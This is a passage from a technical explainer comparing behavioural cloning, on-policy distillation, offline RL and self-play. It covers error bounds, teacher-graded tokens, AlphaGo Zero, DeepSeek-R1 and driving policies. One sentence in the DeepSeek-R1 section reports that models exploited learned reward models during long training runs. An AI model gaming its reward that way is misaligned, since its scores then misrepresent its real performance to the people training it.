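| A separate policy for each step | H·C₁/n | H²·C₁/n |

The quadratic penalty remains only in the bottom right corner. If the expert acts partly at random, the error bound is weaker and shrinks with the square root of n, but for a single reward at the end it still doesn't depend on H. Foster, Block and Misra also cloned experts on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and on the Atari game BeamRider, with rewards rescaled to make the horizons comparable. For a given number of demonstrations, the shortfall did not grow with the horizon in either environment.

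The theorem assumes that some available policy matches the expert exactly, which is usually false when a small model copies a large one. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the error can then grow with the horizon H. If the best available policy has a squared distance of ε² from the expert, cloning may end up at a squared distance of order Hε². In the worst case, any objective that adds up a loss for each token has this factor of H, including the objectives that online methods like DAgger use. An estimator without the factor exists in theory, but it is impractical to compute.

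Continuous actions are another serious exception for robotics. A steering command is a real number, which a copy will practically never reproduce exactly. The chance of departing from the expert somewhere is then 100%, so the guarantee no longer gives a useful limit on the error. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that the error of a smooth, deterministic copy can be exponentially larger in H when it is used than on the expert's data. This can happen even when the system is stable, meaning that disturbances die out on their own.

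Their proof uses two systems that a learner cannot tell apart using the expert's recordings. The steering that stabilizes one destabilizes the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not imitate the expert, so whichever steering the learner picks, small errors explode in one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually gave smaller errors than every learned policy. The proof applies to any method that learns only from the expert's recordings, including offline RL.

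Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid exponential error growth. Two were already popular in robotics, namely having the policy commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) and generating actions with a diffusion model. In their simulation, committing to eight actions at once worked better than choosing one at a time. Varied demonstrations also help, because an expert who strays slightly from the usual path also records how to return to it. Exponential growth is a worst case. In Walker2d, which also has continuous actions, the shortfall did not grow.

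All these guarantees compare the copy with the expert, so none of them implies that the copy will do better than the expert. In the three-action example, the expert would answer "A" to 70% of DAgger's queries, and the copy would settle at a success rate of 55%.

### A teacher that grades every token

Language models have made DAgger's main expense, the expert's time, much smaller. When the expert is a stronger model, it can comment on every token of a learner's attempt in a single pass. This is *on-policy distillation*. The learner, or student, writes an answer to a prompt. The teacher doesn't write anything, but computes the probability it would have given to each token the student chose. The advantage of a token y_t is then

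$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

where π_T is the teacher and s_t is the prompt plus the student's text so far. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the advantage is −3.9. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher 0.8, it is +1.4. Averaged over the student's choices, −A_t is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the counterpart of the forward one that SFT minimizes.

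*On-Policy Distillation*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in October 2025, compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. RL is like playing without a coach and being told only who won. Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice rarely reaches. On-policy distillation is like having someone grade each move one makes.

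One of the company's examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan, which a small model treated as pure arithmetic. The teacher gave the largest penalties to the tokens that began wrong lines of reasoning. It didn't penalize the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the preceding text. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls the token-by-token version of the method myopic because it compares the two models separately at each point in the text and ignores how one token affects the situations that come later.

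The savings can be large. Thinking Machines reproduces these results from the technical report on Qwen3, a family of open models, where both methods started from a student already fine-tuned on a teacher's solutions:

| Training | Score on AIME 2024 (competition maths) | Score on GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher solutions | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
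| … then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| … then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation produced the better model using a tenth of the GPU time. In Thinking Machines' replication, a student model that had reached 60% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts reached 70% after about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. The company estimates that further fine-tuning on teacher solutions would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, but that figure extrapolates a trend to 2 million prompts, and nobody trained a model on that many.

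These comparisons leave out the compute needed to train the teacher. In another experiment, Thinking Machines trained a model with RL for 70 steps and then used it to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy caught up in fewer than 10 steps, with perhaps a fiftieth to a hundredth of the compute, but the RL run had to finish first. The company argues that RL uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, while distillation only has to pass that strategy on.

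By 2026, the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 had all adopted on-policy distillation. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) investigated when it fails. They gave a student model of 1.5 billion parameters two different teachers. The first was the same model after RL, and the student recovered more than 80% of the difference in scores. The second was a model of 7 billion parameters from the student's own family. It scored slightly higher than the first teacher, but the student learned nothing from it. Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher has to offer something new, not just a higher score from the same training recipe.

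They then reversed the roles and made the RL-trained model the student. It lost everything it had gained from RL when its own earlier version was the teacher. It fell to about the same level when the teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model, even though that model scored slightly higher than the student. The training signal measures only how closely the student agrees with the teacher, not whether its answers are right.

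Long answers also cause trouble for the teacher. Li and colleagues took student answers of more than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and had the teacher continue. The teacher raised accuracy by 37 percentage points when it took over after 1,000 tokens, but by only 2 when it took over after 16,000. By then, the student's text had put the teacher in a position that it wouldn't have reached on its own and could hardly recover from. Limits of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens per answer worked best in training, while runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 collapsed late in training. The instability began at the ends of the answers and spread towards the beginning.

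Some of these failures have remedies. Li and colleagues found that when student and teacher reason too differently, distillation works much better if the student is first fine-tuned on 200,000 of the teacher's answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the changes in a teacher's probabilities during its RL training as the training signal, so that a weaker model can teach a stronger one. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) moves the grading earlier in training, when the student continues passages of ordinary text and a fixed teacher scores the continuations without a verifier.

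### When errors are a reason for RL

Like DAgger, RL handles distribution shift by training on situations the policy itself reaches, but it needs a score where DAgger needs the right action. Accumulating error is therefore a reason to prefer RL when nobody can say what to do in the learner's own situations but someone can still score the outcome. For example, the experts may have left only recordings, or the learner may be 16,000 tokens into an argument that no teacher can salvage.

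If a capable expert or teacher is available, using one is usually the more efficient solution because its feedback is much denser. A score for a finished attempt gives roughly the same small amount of information whether the attempt took a hundred tokens or ten thousand, while a teacher's grades give some for every token.

Better demonstrations may be enough even without anyone to consult. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. SFT fell behind RL when it had one correct solution per problem. The model learned more from solutions by an RL-trained version of itself than from those by a stronger but less similar model, as we would expect from distribution shift. SFT caught up when it had about 138,000 solutions, the same as the number of attempts RL had used. Training on the best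 mixture of solutions beat RL, but 90% of that mixture came from the RL-trained model, so RL had already found most of the solutions.

Another option is inverse RL, in which the learner practises against a reward inferred from the demonstrations and so encounters its own mistakes without an expert present. This requires exploration, and in the worst case the learner has to try every path to find the one that earns the reward. According to *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025), efficient versions reduce this exploration by starting practice attempts from situations in the expert's recordings. The expert's limits still carry over to the reward, because it is inferred from the expert's demonstrations.

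Sometimes an expert is present but not good enough to copy. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision has correctly spotted the problem, but a car that learned to brake like that would drive badly. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses only the timing of the expert's interventions. The action that led to an intervention gets a reward of −1, every other action gets 0, and RL trains the policy to avoid interventions. This works only if people intervene more often when the policy is doing badly. On simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks, the method did two to three times as well on average as the best variants of DAgger, and its lead grew as the experts got worse.

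## Improving on recorded behaviour with reward labels

In the three-action log, it is easy to see from the results that B works best. Most tasks are harder because an attempt has many steps and often a single score at the end. If a robot spills the coffee after 400 movements, the whole recording is labelled "failed" even though most of the movements were fine, so offline RL has to determine which steps helped.

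### What a step was worth

The *value* of a situation, V(s), is the expected return from that situation on. Q(s,a) is the expected return if action a is taken first, and the *advantage* of that action is Q(s,a) − V(s).

The simplest way to estimate values is to check how the recorded attempts ended. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) does this for robots that fold laundry and make espresso. Each step has a reward of −1, a failed attempt receives a large extra penalty, and a network learns to predict the total remaining reward from the camera images. In a successful attempt, this total is minus the number of steps left. If the predicted value drops suddenly during a recording, the robot has probably made a mistake there.

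Values estimated this way assume that the recorded people will also finish the attempt. The alternative is to assume that the learner will make the best choice at every later step:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

Here s' is the next situation and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Repeating this update carries the value of a success backwards, one step at a time, to the choices that made it possible.

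Suppose a log records people trying to leave a maze. Half of them take a side door and get out 30% of the time. The other half walk to a crossing. Of these, 90% turn left and get out 10% of the time, and 10% turn right and get out 90% of the time.

| Method | Choice at the entrance | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning everyone | half and half | 24% |
| Cloning only the successful attempts | side door 62.5% | 37.5% |
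| Best choice, given how the recorded people continue | side door | 30% |
| Best choice, given the best continuation | crossing, then right | 90% |

The third method goes wrong because most people at the crossing turned left, which makes the crossing look worth only 18%. A second round of improvement would fix this, since the learner would by then turn right. The last method joins the first half of one attempt to the second half of another, which researchers call *stitching*, so it would work even if everyone who turned right had entered the maze somewhere else. Failed attempts are useful for this because many contain good segments.

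### Distrusting a lucky success

Choosing the action with the highest estimated success rate is risky, because an estimate based on few trials can be much too high. Suppose the three-action log also contains an action E, which the expert tried once with success. Its estimated success rate is 100%, so a naive learner prefers it to B. If that estimate is too high, the error spreads backwards in a longer task, because every earlier step that leads to E also looks better than it is. An online learner would soon correct the estimate by trying E, but an offline learner can't try it.

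The usual remedy is pessimism. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) analyses a learner that scores each action by a lower confidence bound, which is the estimate minus a penalty that shrinks as the action appears more often. With a penalty of 1/√n for an action recorded n times, E scores 1 − 1 = 0 and B scores 0.90 − 0.07 = 0.83, so the learner chooses B. For long tasks, the learner subtracts the penalty from the reward in every update of Q. Other algorithms exclude rarely recorded actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used method for neural networks, makes the value estimates pessimistic during training.

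### The coverage constant

How well all this works depends on whether the recordings contain the best behaviour often enough. Rashidinejad and colleagues measure this with a constant C\*, the smallest number for which

$$\frac{d^*(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}\;\le\;C^*\quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

Here d\*(s,a) is the share of time the best policy spends taking action a in situation s, and μ(s,a) is the share of the data with that situation and action. If the best policy produced the data, C\* is 1. In the three-action log, the best policy always chooses B, which makes up a fifth of the data, so C\* is 5.

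Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, use C\* to compare the two methods. They consider tasks in which the return of an attempt is at most 1, such as a single reward for success. This is why H appears in their bounds without the square of the classical bound for cloning. Up to constant factors, the shortfalls from the best policy are at most

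$$\text{cloning:}\quad \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2}+\frac{|S|H\iota}{N}$$

$$\text{offline RL:}\quad \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H\iota}{N}}+\frac{C^*|S|H\iota}{N}$$

N is the number of recorded steps, |S| is the number of possible situations, and ι stands for logarithmic factors. H is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ). More data shrinks every term except the first one for cloning, which doesn't contain N. That term is the performance lost by copying the recorded people's mistakes.

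With 100 situations, a horizon of 100, and constants and logarithms left out, the bounds come to:

| Recorded steps | Cloning, C\* = 1 | Offline RL, C\* = 1 | Cloning, C\* = 1.01 | Offline RL, C\* = 1.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

Cloning has the better guarantee on perfect data, but a deviation of one per cent reverses the order. These guarantees are upper limits on the loss, and they are often loose. In the three-action example, the first term of the limit for cloning allows a loss of 2, while the actual loss is 0.35.

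If C\* is exactly 1 and nothing else is known about the task, no method can do better than cloning. Kumar and colleagues prove that every learner then has a worst-case shortfall of at least about |S|H/N, which cloning matches up to logarithmic factors. All of the loss comes from situations missing from the recordings, where reward labels don't help and both methods can only guess.

Rashidinejad and colleagues found that one pessimistic algorithm can work well on both kinds of data. Its shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/N on nearly perfect recordings, as it does for cloning, and in proportion to 1/√N on mixed recordings. For tasks with one decision per attempt and at least two possible situations, they proved that no method has a better worst-case rate, even one given C\* in advance. With only one situation, however, if the best action makes up more than half of the data, picking the most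 common action gives an error that shrinks faster, exponentially with N. This is due to the same voting effect that let the chess networks outperform their teachers.

### Three situations that favour offline RL

The recordings of a skilled expert are rarely perfect, and Kumar and colleagues identify three situations in which rewards then help.

In many tasks, only a few situations are critical. A robot can approach a cup from many directions, but it has to close its gripper in the right way. Kumar and colleagues call a situation non-critical if a large set of actions there are almost as good as the best one (within ε/H of it, for some small ε) and the rest are clearly worse. In these situations, offline RL quickly learns from rewards which actions to avoid, while cloning uses its data to reproduce the exact mixture of acceptable ones. If an attempt contains about one critical situation on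 average, offline RL has a smaller worst-case shortfall than cloning. The proof assumes that the data cover every situation as often as the best policy visits it, and every action a minimum number of times. Offline RL loses this advantage when every situation is critical, as on a cliff edge where any wrong step is fatal.

A change in starting positions also raises C\* above 1, even if the expert acts perfectly. For example, a delivery robot might have to start from the car park when most of its recordings begin at the front gate. It then depends heavily on the few recordings that pass through the car park.

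The most surprising case is noisy data, in which a clumsy expert shows both the mistakes and their consequences. The formal condition is that any situation and action on which the best policy spends at least b/H of its time must make up at least a share b of the data. The bound for offline RL then becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{H\iota}{bN}}+\frac{H\iota}{bN}+\sqrt{b\iota}+\frac{C^*|S|\iota}{N}$$

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the shortfall can grow with √H, compared with H for cloning on expert data. But at the value of b they choose for this comparison, their bound on the shortfall is larger than 1, the highest possible return, so it guarantees nothing. The case for noisy data therefore depends mainly on their experiments.

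### What the experiments found

Kumar and colleagues first tested small grid worlds, where the theory applies directly. Cloning did best on perfect data, but offline RL did much better when the starting positions changed or the data included random behaviour.

They then trained simulated robot arms on camera images, using CQL for offline RL. A script generated the expert demonstrations, and a noisy version of the script generated the failed attempts. The datasets were the same size.

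| Task | Cloning, expert data | Untuned offline RL, expert data | Tuned offline RL, expert data | Offline RL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |

When trained on the same expert data, tuned offline RL outperformed cloning by 9 to 32 percentage points. Switching offline RL to noisy recordings added another 40 to 62 points. So most of the improvement came from the broader, noisy data, which offline RL can use because the reward labels show which attempts failed. On seven Atari games, offline RL on noisy data also clearly outperformed cloning on expert data.

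CQL's results depended heavily on tuning. Across 11 expert datasets, including the three above, untuned CQL had a lower average success rate than cloning on nine. After tuning, it led on eight, though some leads were within the variation between runs. In a medium-sized maze, for example, tuning raised CQL's success rate from 20.8% to 55.9%, against 53.2% for cloning. Kumar and colleagues tuned it without any new trials, by watching the value estimates and adjusting the network when they became extremely negative or stayed stable. For cloning, they reported the best checkpoint from the whole run, an advantage that offline RL didn't have.

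Cloning still did better than CQL on a door-opening task with human demonstrations, by 86.3% to 79.1%. In a large maze, cloning succeeded 4.8% of the time and CQL never did. When the recordings started from more varied positions in the medium maze, CQL led by 67.0% to 55.2%, as the theory predicts.

### Cloning with the help of rewards

One simpler way to use the rewards is filtered cloning, as in the second row of the maze table. It lowers C\* by discarding bad attempts, but this leaves less data and loses the good segments of failed attempts. Kumar and colleagues therefore expect offline RL to do better, though they analyse filtered cloning only in theory.

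Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, found the opposite. Their data came from partly trained RL agents that controlled a simulated arm and received one reward at the end of each successful attempt. On the cube-lifting task, the agents had succeeded in 244 of 1,500 attempts.

| Task | Plain cloning | Filtered cloning | Offline RL (CQL) |
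|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 46% | 94% | 60% |
| Pick and place a can | 45% | 84% | 0% |

Omori and colleagues also tested simulated walking robots, with the total reward given only at the end of each attempt. Cloning the top 10% of attempts scored 78 on average, compared with 41 for CQL and 39 for plain cloning. This is probably because CQL has to carry a single final reward back through hundreds of steps, which introduces errors, while a filter uses the final result directly. They took their CQL settings from an earlier study, so better tuning might narrow the difference. Given these results, filtered cloning is still the first method to try when rewards are sparse and enough attempts succeeded.

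The other reward-aware method is a single round of improvement. One estimates the values of the recorded behaviour, then clones it with extra weight on actions that have a high advantage:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,e^{A(s,a)/\beta}$$

As β increases, the policy follows the advantages less closely and stays nearer the copy. Kumar and colleagues prove that several rounds can do much better than one when the data allow stitching, as in the maze. On the Atari games, a single round performed much worse than CQL with the same noisy data, even though they used new trials to tune the single-round method.

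The ranking was reversed in the strategy game StarCraft II. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) trained agents on about 1.4 million games between human players from the top 22%. Only methods with a single round of improvement beat cloning. Methods that learned Q-values did worse, and some of the methods tested won no games against the weakest opponent. The best agent won 90% of its games against an earlier cloned agent, although part of that gain probably came from an improved network.

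A single round of policy improvement requires only an estimate of how good the recorded behaviour was, which can be made from the data. Each further round requires evaluating a policy that has moved further from the data. Further rounds help in a maze with a few well-travelled corridors, but StarCraft II has about 10²⁶ possible actions at every step, so the data can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

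### Offline RL on robots since 2025

Park and Levine (2026) write in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that cloning is still the main method for large-scale robot control. Recent systems add offline RL to cloning instead of replacing it.

Amin and colleagues at Physical Intelligence pre-trained a robot model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They labelled each action "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" and gave the model the label as an extra input. The model learned from all the recordings and could then be prompted to produce positive actions. Even successful demonstrations differ in speed, so the labels carry information that plain cloning ignores. After fine-tuning on good demonstrations, this model did better than one trained only by cloning. But the largest gains required practice on the robots, which more than doubled the number of successful tasks per hour for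 espresso and varied laundry, compared with the offline model.

The values in this system describe the recorded behaviour, as in the third row of the maze table. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that full Q-learning is better in principle but found the simpler estimate highly reliable.

In *OGPO*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested offline RL in simulation. They split recordings wherever the gripper opened or closed, rewarded the robot for progress towards the end of each segment, and combined advantage-weighted cloning with ordinary cloning. This method raised the average success rate of a model cloned from a few demonstrations from 77.1% to 97.1% on a standard benchmark. Cloning the full set of demonstrations reached 96.85%, so on normal runs offline RL brought almost no benefit over having more demonstrations. But when they briefly forced the gripper to do the opposite of its command,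 offline RL succeeded 87.7% of the time, compared with 76.8% for full cloning. Offline RL did slightly worse than cloning when the camera angles changed.

In *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?*, Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025) had robots alternate between collecting a batch of attempts and training on everything recorded so far. Over 10 to 20 rounds on six simulated tasks, filtered cloning improved at first and then stalled, while learning with Q-values continued to improve and gained more from larger batches. Filtered cloning discards failed attempts, but a Q-function can learn from them which actions to avoid. The best way to use the Q-values was to sample several actions from a cloned policy and take the one with the highest value, which keeps the robot close to behaviour it has seen.

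### Actions nobody took

Every method in this section chooses actions that appear in the recordings or closely resemble ones that do. If action D is the best one and the expert never took it, μ is zero for D, C\* is infinite and the guarantees for offline RL no longer apply. A neural network will still produce a value for D by extrapolating from other actions, but the log contains no data to check or correct that value. A pessimistic learner therefore avoids D, even if D would have succeeded every time.

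Stitching can find a route through the maze that nobody walked in full, but each part of the route must appear in some recording. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method, which may not recover from a disturbance far outside its recordings.

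## Finding behaviour that no expert showed

An offline learner avoids an action when the log has no record of it, but a learner that can make new attempts can try the action and see what happens.

### How a rare action takes over

Each round of online RL makes higher-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose action D always succeeds, but the expert never used it. A neural network trained to copy the expert might still give D a probability of 0.1%, because such networks hardly ever give an action a probability of exactly zero, even if it never appears in their training data. About one attempt in a thousand then uses D. That attempt scores 1 while the average attempt scores 0.55, so the update makes D more likely.

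Applying the weighting rule for a single round of improvement, π_new ∝ π_old e^{A/β}, again and again shows where this leads. With β = 0.1 and accurate success rates, the policy changes like this:

| Round | A | B | D | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the copy) | 70% | 20% | 0.1% | 55% |
| 1 | 6% | 93% | 1.3% | 88% |
| 3 | 0% | 91% | 9% | 91% |
| 6 | 0% | 33% | 67% | 97% |
| 10 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 99.9% |

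B's probability rises first because the copy already chose B fairly often, and D overtakes it only in the sixth round. As the learner chooses D more often, it gets more evidence about D. If D's first success had been luck, later failures would have lowered its probability again.

The same process can assemble behaviour that the first policy would almost never produce. For example, if a strategy needs three unusual moves and the first policy makes each with a probability of 1%, it makes all three together about once in a million attempts. If the first move improves the score a little by itself, training makes it common, and the learner then gets many chances to discover that the second move helps too. Once each move has a probability of 50%, the full strategy appears in one out of eight attempts. But if no move helps without the other two, the learner has to find all three together by luck.

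### Go without human games

The first versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began by learning to imitate human play from thousands of amateur and professional games (Google DeepMind, 2017). One network learned to predict the human experts' moves, and RL then refined it. A second network learned to predict the winner of a game by training on games the first network played against itself. AlphaGo used both networks to search through possible continuations. This program beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

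*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program trained without human games. It started from random play and was given only the rules, the scoring and the symmetries of the board. Its single network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move and a value v, which predicts who will win.

Before every move, the program runs 1,600 simulated continuations. In each position along the way, it follows the move with the highest value of

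$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here Q(s,a) is the average predicted result of the simulations that took move a in position s, and P(s,a) is the network's probability for that move. N(s,a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. At first the search favours moves to which the network assigns a high probability. A move that keeps leading to good positions then gets more visits, even if its probability was low. The program plays moves according to their visit counts, which usually gives a much stronger move than the network alone would.

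After the game, the network trains on every position in it with the loss

$$(z-v)^2\;-\;\sum_a \pi_{\text{search}}(a\mid s)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\;+\;c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, π_search is the distribution of visits, and the last term keeps the weights small. The middle term is a cloning loss. AlphaGo Zero therefore learns its moves by imitation, but the expert it imitates is its own search, and that expert improves whenever the network does. A perfect copy of a fixed expert has nothing left to learn, whereas here each copy makes the next expert better.

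Two details keep the program from settling too early on one way of playing. At the start of each search, it mixes random noise into the network's probabilities, with a weight of 25%, so that it can try any legal move. It also always plays an opponent as strong as itself. Against a weak fixed opponent, a good player would soon win every game and learn nothing from the results. *TerraZero* (2026), which applies self-play to driving, describes it as an automatic curriculum because the other players become more competent as the policy does.

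AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to 0.

Silver and colleagues compared self-play with imitation by training a second network of the same design to predict moves in human games from the KGS Go server. They tested both networks on professional games that neither had trained on.

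| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The human-trained network was better at predicting a professional's moves, but it played worse. With both networks using search, the self-taught player overtook the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. (The paper's text says the human-trained network predicted the winner better, but the errors above come from the paper's own table, and lower is better.) The human games in this test came from amateurs, so a network trained on professional games might have played better. That can't explain the whole difference, since AlphaGo Zero also became far stronger than the professionals.

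After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. After 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and influence. It rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, and later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. Yet it was late to understand ladders, a capturing pattern that human beginners learn in their first lessons. A larger version, trained for 40 days, was the strongest player in the world and still chose the same move as professionals 51.3% of the time.

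A last match tested whether starting from human games helps in the long run. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but it began training on human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, yet the larger version of AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against it. Master also used handcrafted inputs, so the human games may not be the only reason it lost, but they clearly weren't needed to reach this level.

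### Reasoning without worked solutions

Go has perfect rules and a clear winner, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) applied a similar idea to language models. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which was trained only to predict text, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese company, suspected that human solutions would limit what the model could find, because people often leave out the steps in which they check their work or change their minds.

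The reward gave equal weight to getting the final answer right and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. A program checked the answer against the answer key or, for code, by running tests. The reward did not depend on how the model reasoned. The researchers avoided learned reward models here because they had seen models exploit them in long training runs.

Training used GRPO, with 16 attempts at each question and 32 questions per step, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong American high-school students, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. Both of these final scores are far above the average human competitor's.

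The model's solutions also grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and it began to check its results, revisit earlier steps and try other approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in its reasoning. In one example, it stopped partway through an equation with nested square roots and started again from the beginning. No one had written a demonstration of this for the problem. Longer reasoning produced more correct answers, so the training update made it more likely. Part of the gain also depended on the length limit. Accuracy and length both jumped when the researchers doubled the limit to 65,536 tokens per answer.

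Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started from scratch, the base model had already trained on web pages and e-books. This text included a great deal of mathematical reasoning and many answers generated by OpenAI's models. A later section covers how much RL adds to what a language model can already do.

The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single solution, as one would expect when the reward depends only on the final answer. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers therefore went back to the same base model, trained it on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, and then added several more rounds of training.

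| | R1-Zero | After the readable examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 78.8% |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |

Imitating a few thousand examples made the model much better than R1-Zero at following instructions, but much worse at competition maths. Later RL recovered the score on AIME but not on the Chinese maths olympiad. The original reward was only for correct solutions, but people also wanted readable ones, so the researchers added a reward for sticking to one language. This lowered performance slightly.

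### Driving where the recordings run out

Human drivers rarely crash, which makes their recordings a poor source of lessons on how to avoid crashing. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, tested whether a reward could fill this gap. They worked at the self-driving company Waymo and had more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco, cut into segments of ten seconds. Their policy maximizes a sum of two objectives:

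$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]$$

The first term is RL in a simulator, with a reward that falls when the car comes within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The second is cloning from recordings. The reward can be this simple because the policy learns good driving in general from the recordings. Both terms guide the policy in common situations, but in rare ones most of the guidance comes from the reward.

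A separate model estimated how likely each segment was to lead to a collision or near miss. Lu and colleagues trained every method on the hardest 10% of segments, and counted a test segment as a failure if the car hit something or left the road.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Distance covered compared with the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
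| Imitation with practice in the simulator | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus RL | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, combining imitation with RL led to 38% fewer failures than the best imitation method. Across all segments, that imitation method did slightly better than the combination and made more progress, while RL alone had the most failures, swerved more and accelerated abruptly. RL alone also covered much less distance, probably because a reward for keeping clear of obstacles gave little incentive to make progress. Lu and colleagues found that a small extra reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance with little loss of safety.

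The combined method may also drive better than its simulator results suggest. The other cars replayed their recorded movements and could not react, which made the test unfair to a policy that found a new way to drive. If the policy braked where the human had not, the car behind drove into it. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined method and found that 15 were of this kind, compared with 6 of 40 for the imitation method.

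### Driving from self-play alone

Self-play removes this problem, because every other car can respond. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy at Apple without any human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, puts up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on a map, all controlled by copies of one small network. Each gets rewards for reaching its destination and keeping to its lane, and penalties for collisions, red lights and harsh movements. The weights of these terms vary at random between road users, so some drive cautiously, others run red lights, and a few go against the traffic. Each copy receives its own reward weights but not the others', so it has to cope with neighbours it can't predict.

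One training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight GPUs. A million kilometres costs less than $5.

In one test, a blocked motorway forces several lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they drove forward without colliding, but only those on the right got through. At about five billion steps, the cars began to merge across several lanes, and at 100 billion every car succeeded reliably. Nobody had shown the policy a merge or rewarded it for one, but cars that merged reached their destinations more often.

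Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested the finished policy on three standard benchmarks, and it beat the best specialized system on each. One, Waymax, starts from recorded human driving, and the other cars follow a simple traffic model. The policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenarios, and the researchers judged only five of these to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. The policy also scored 0.62 for realism on a benchmark that compares simulated traffic with human driving, higher than several methods that had learned from human data.

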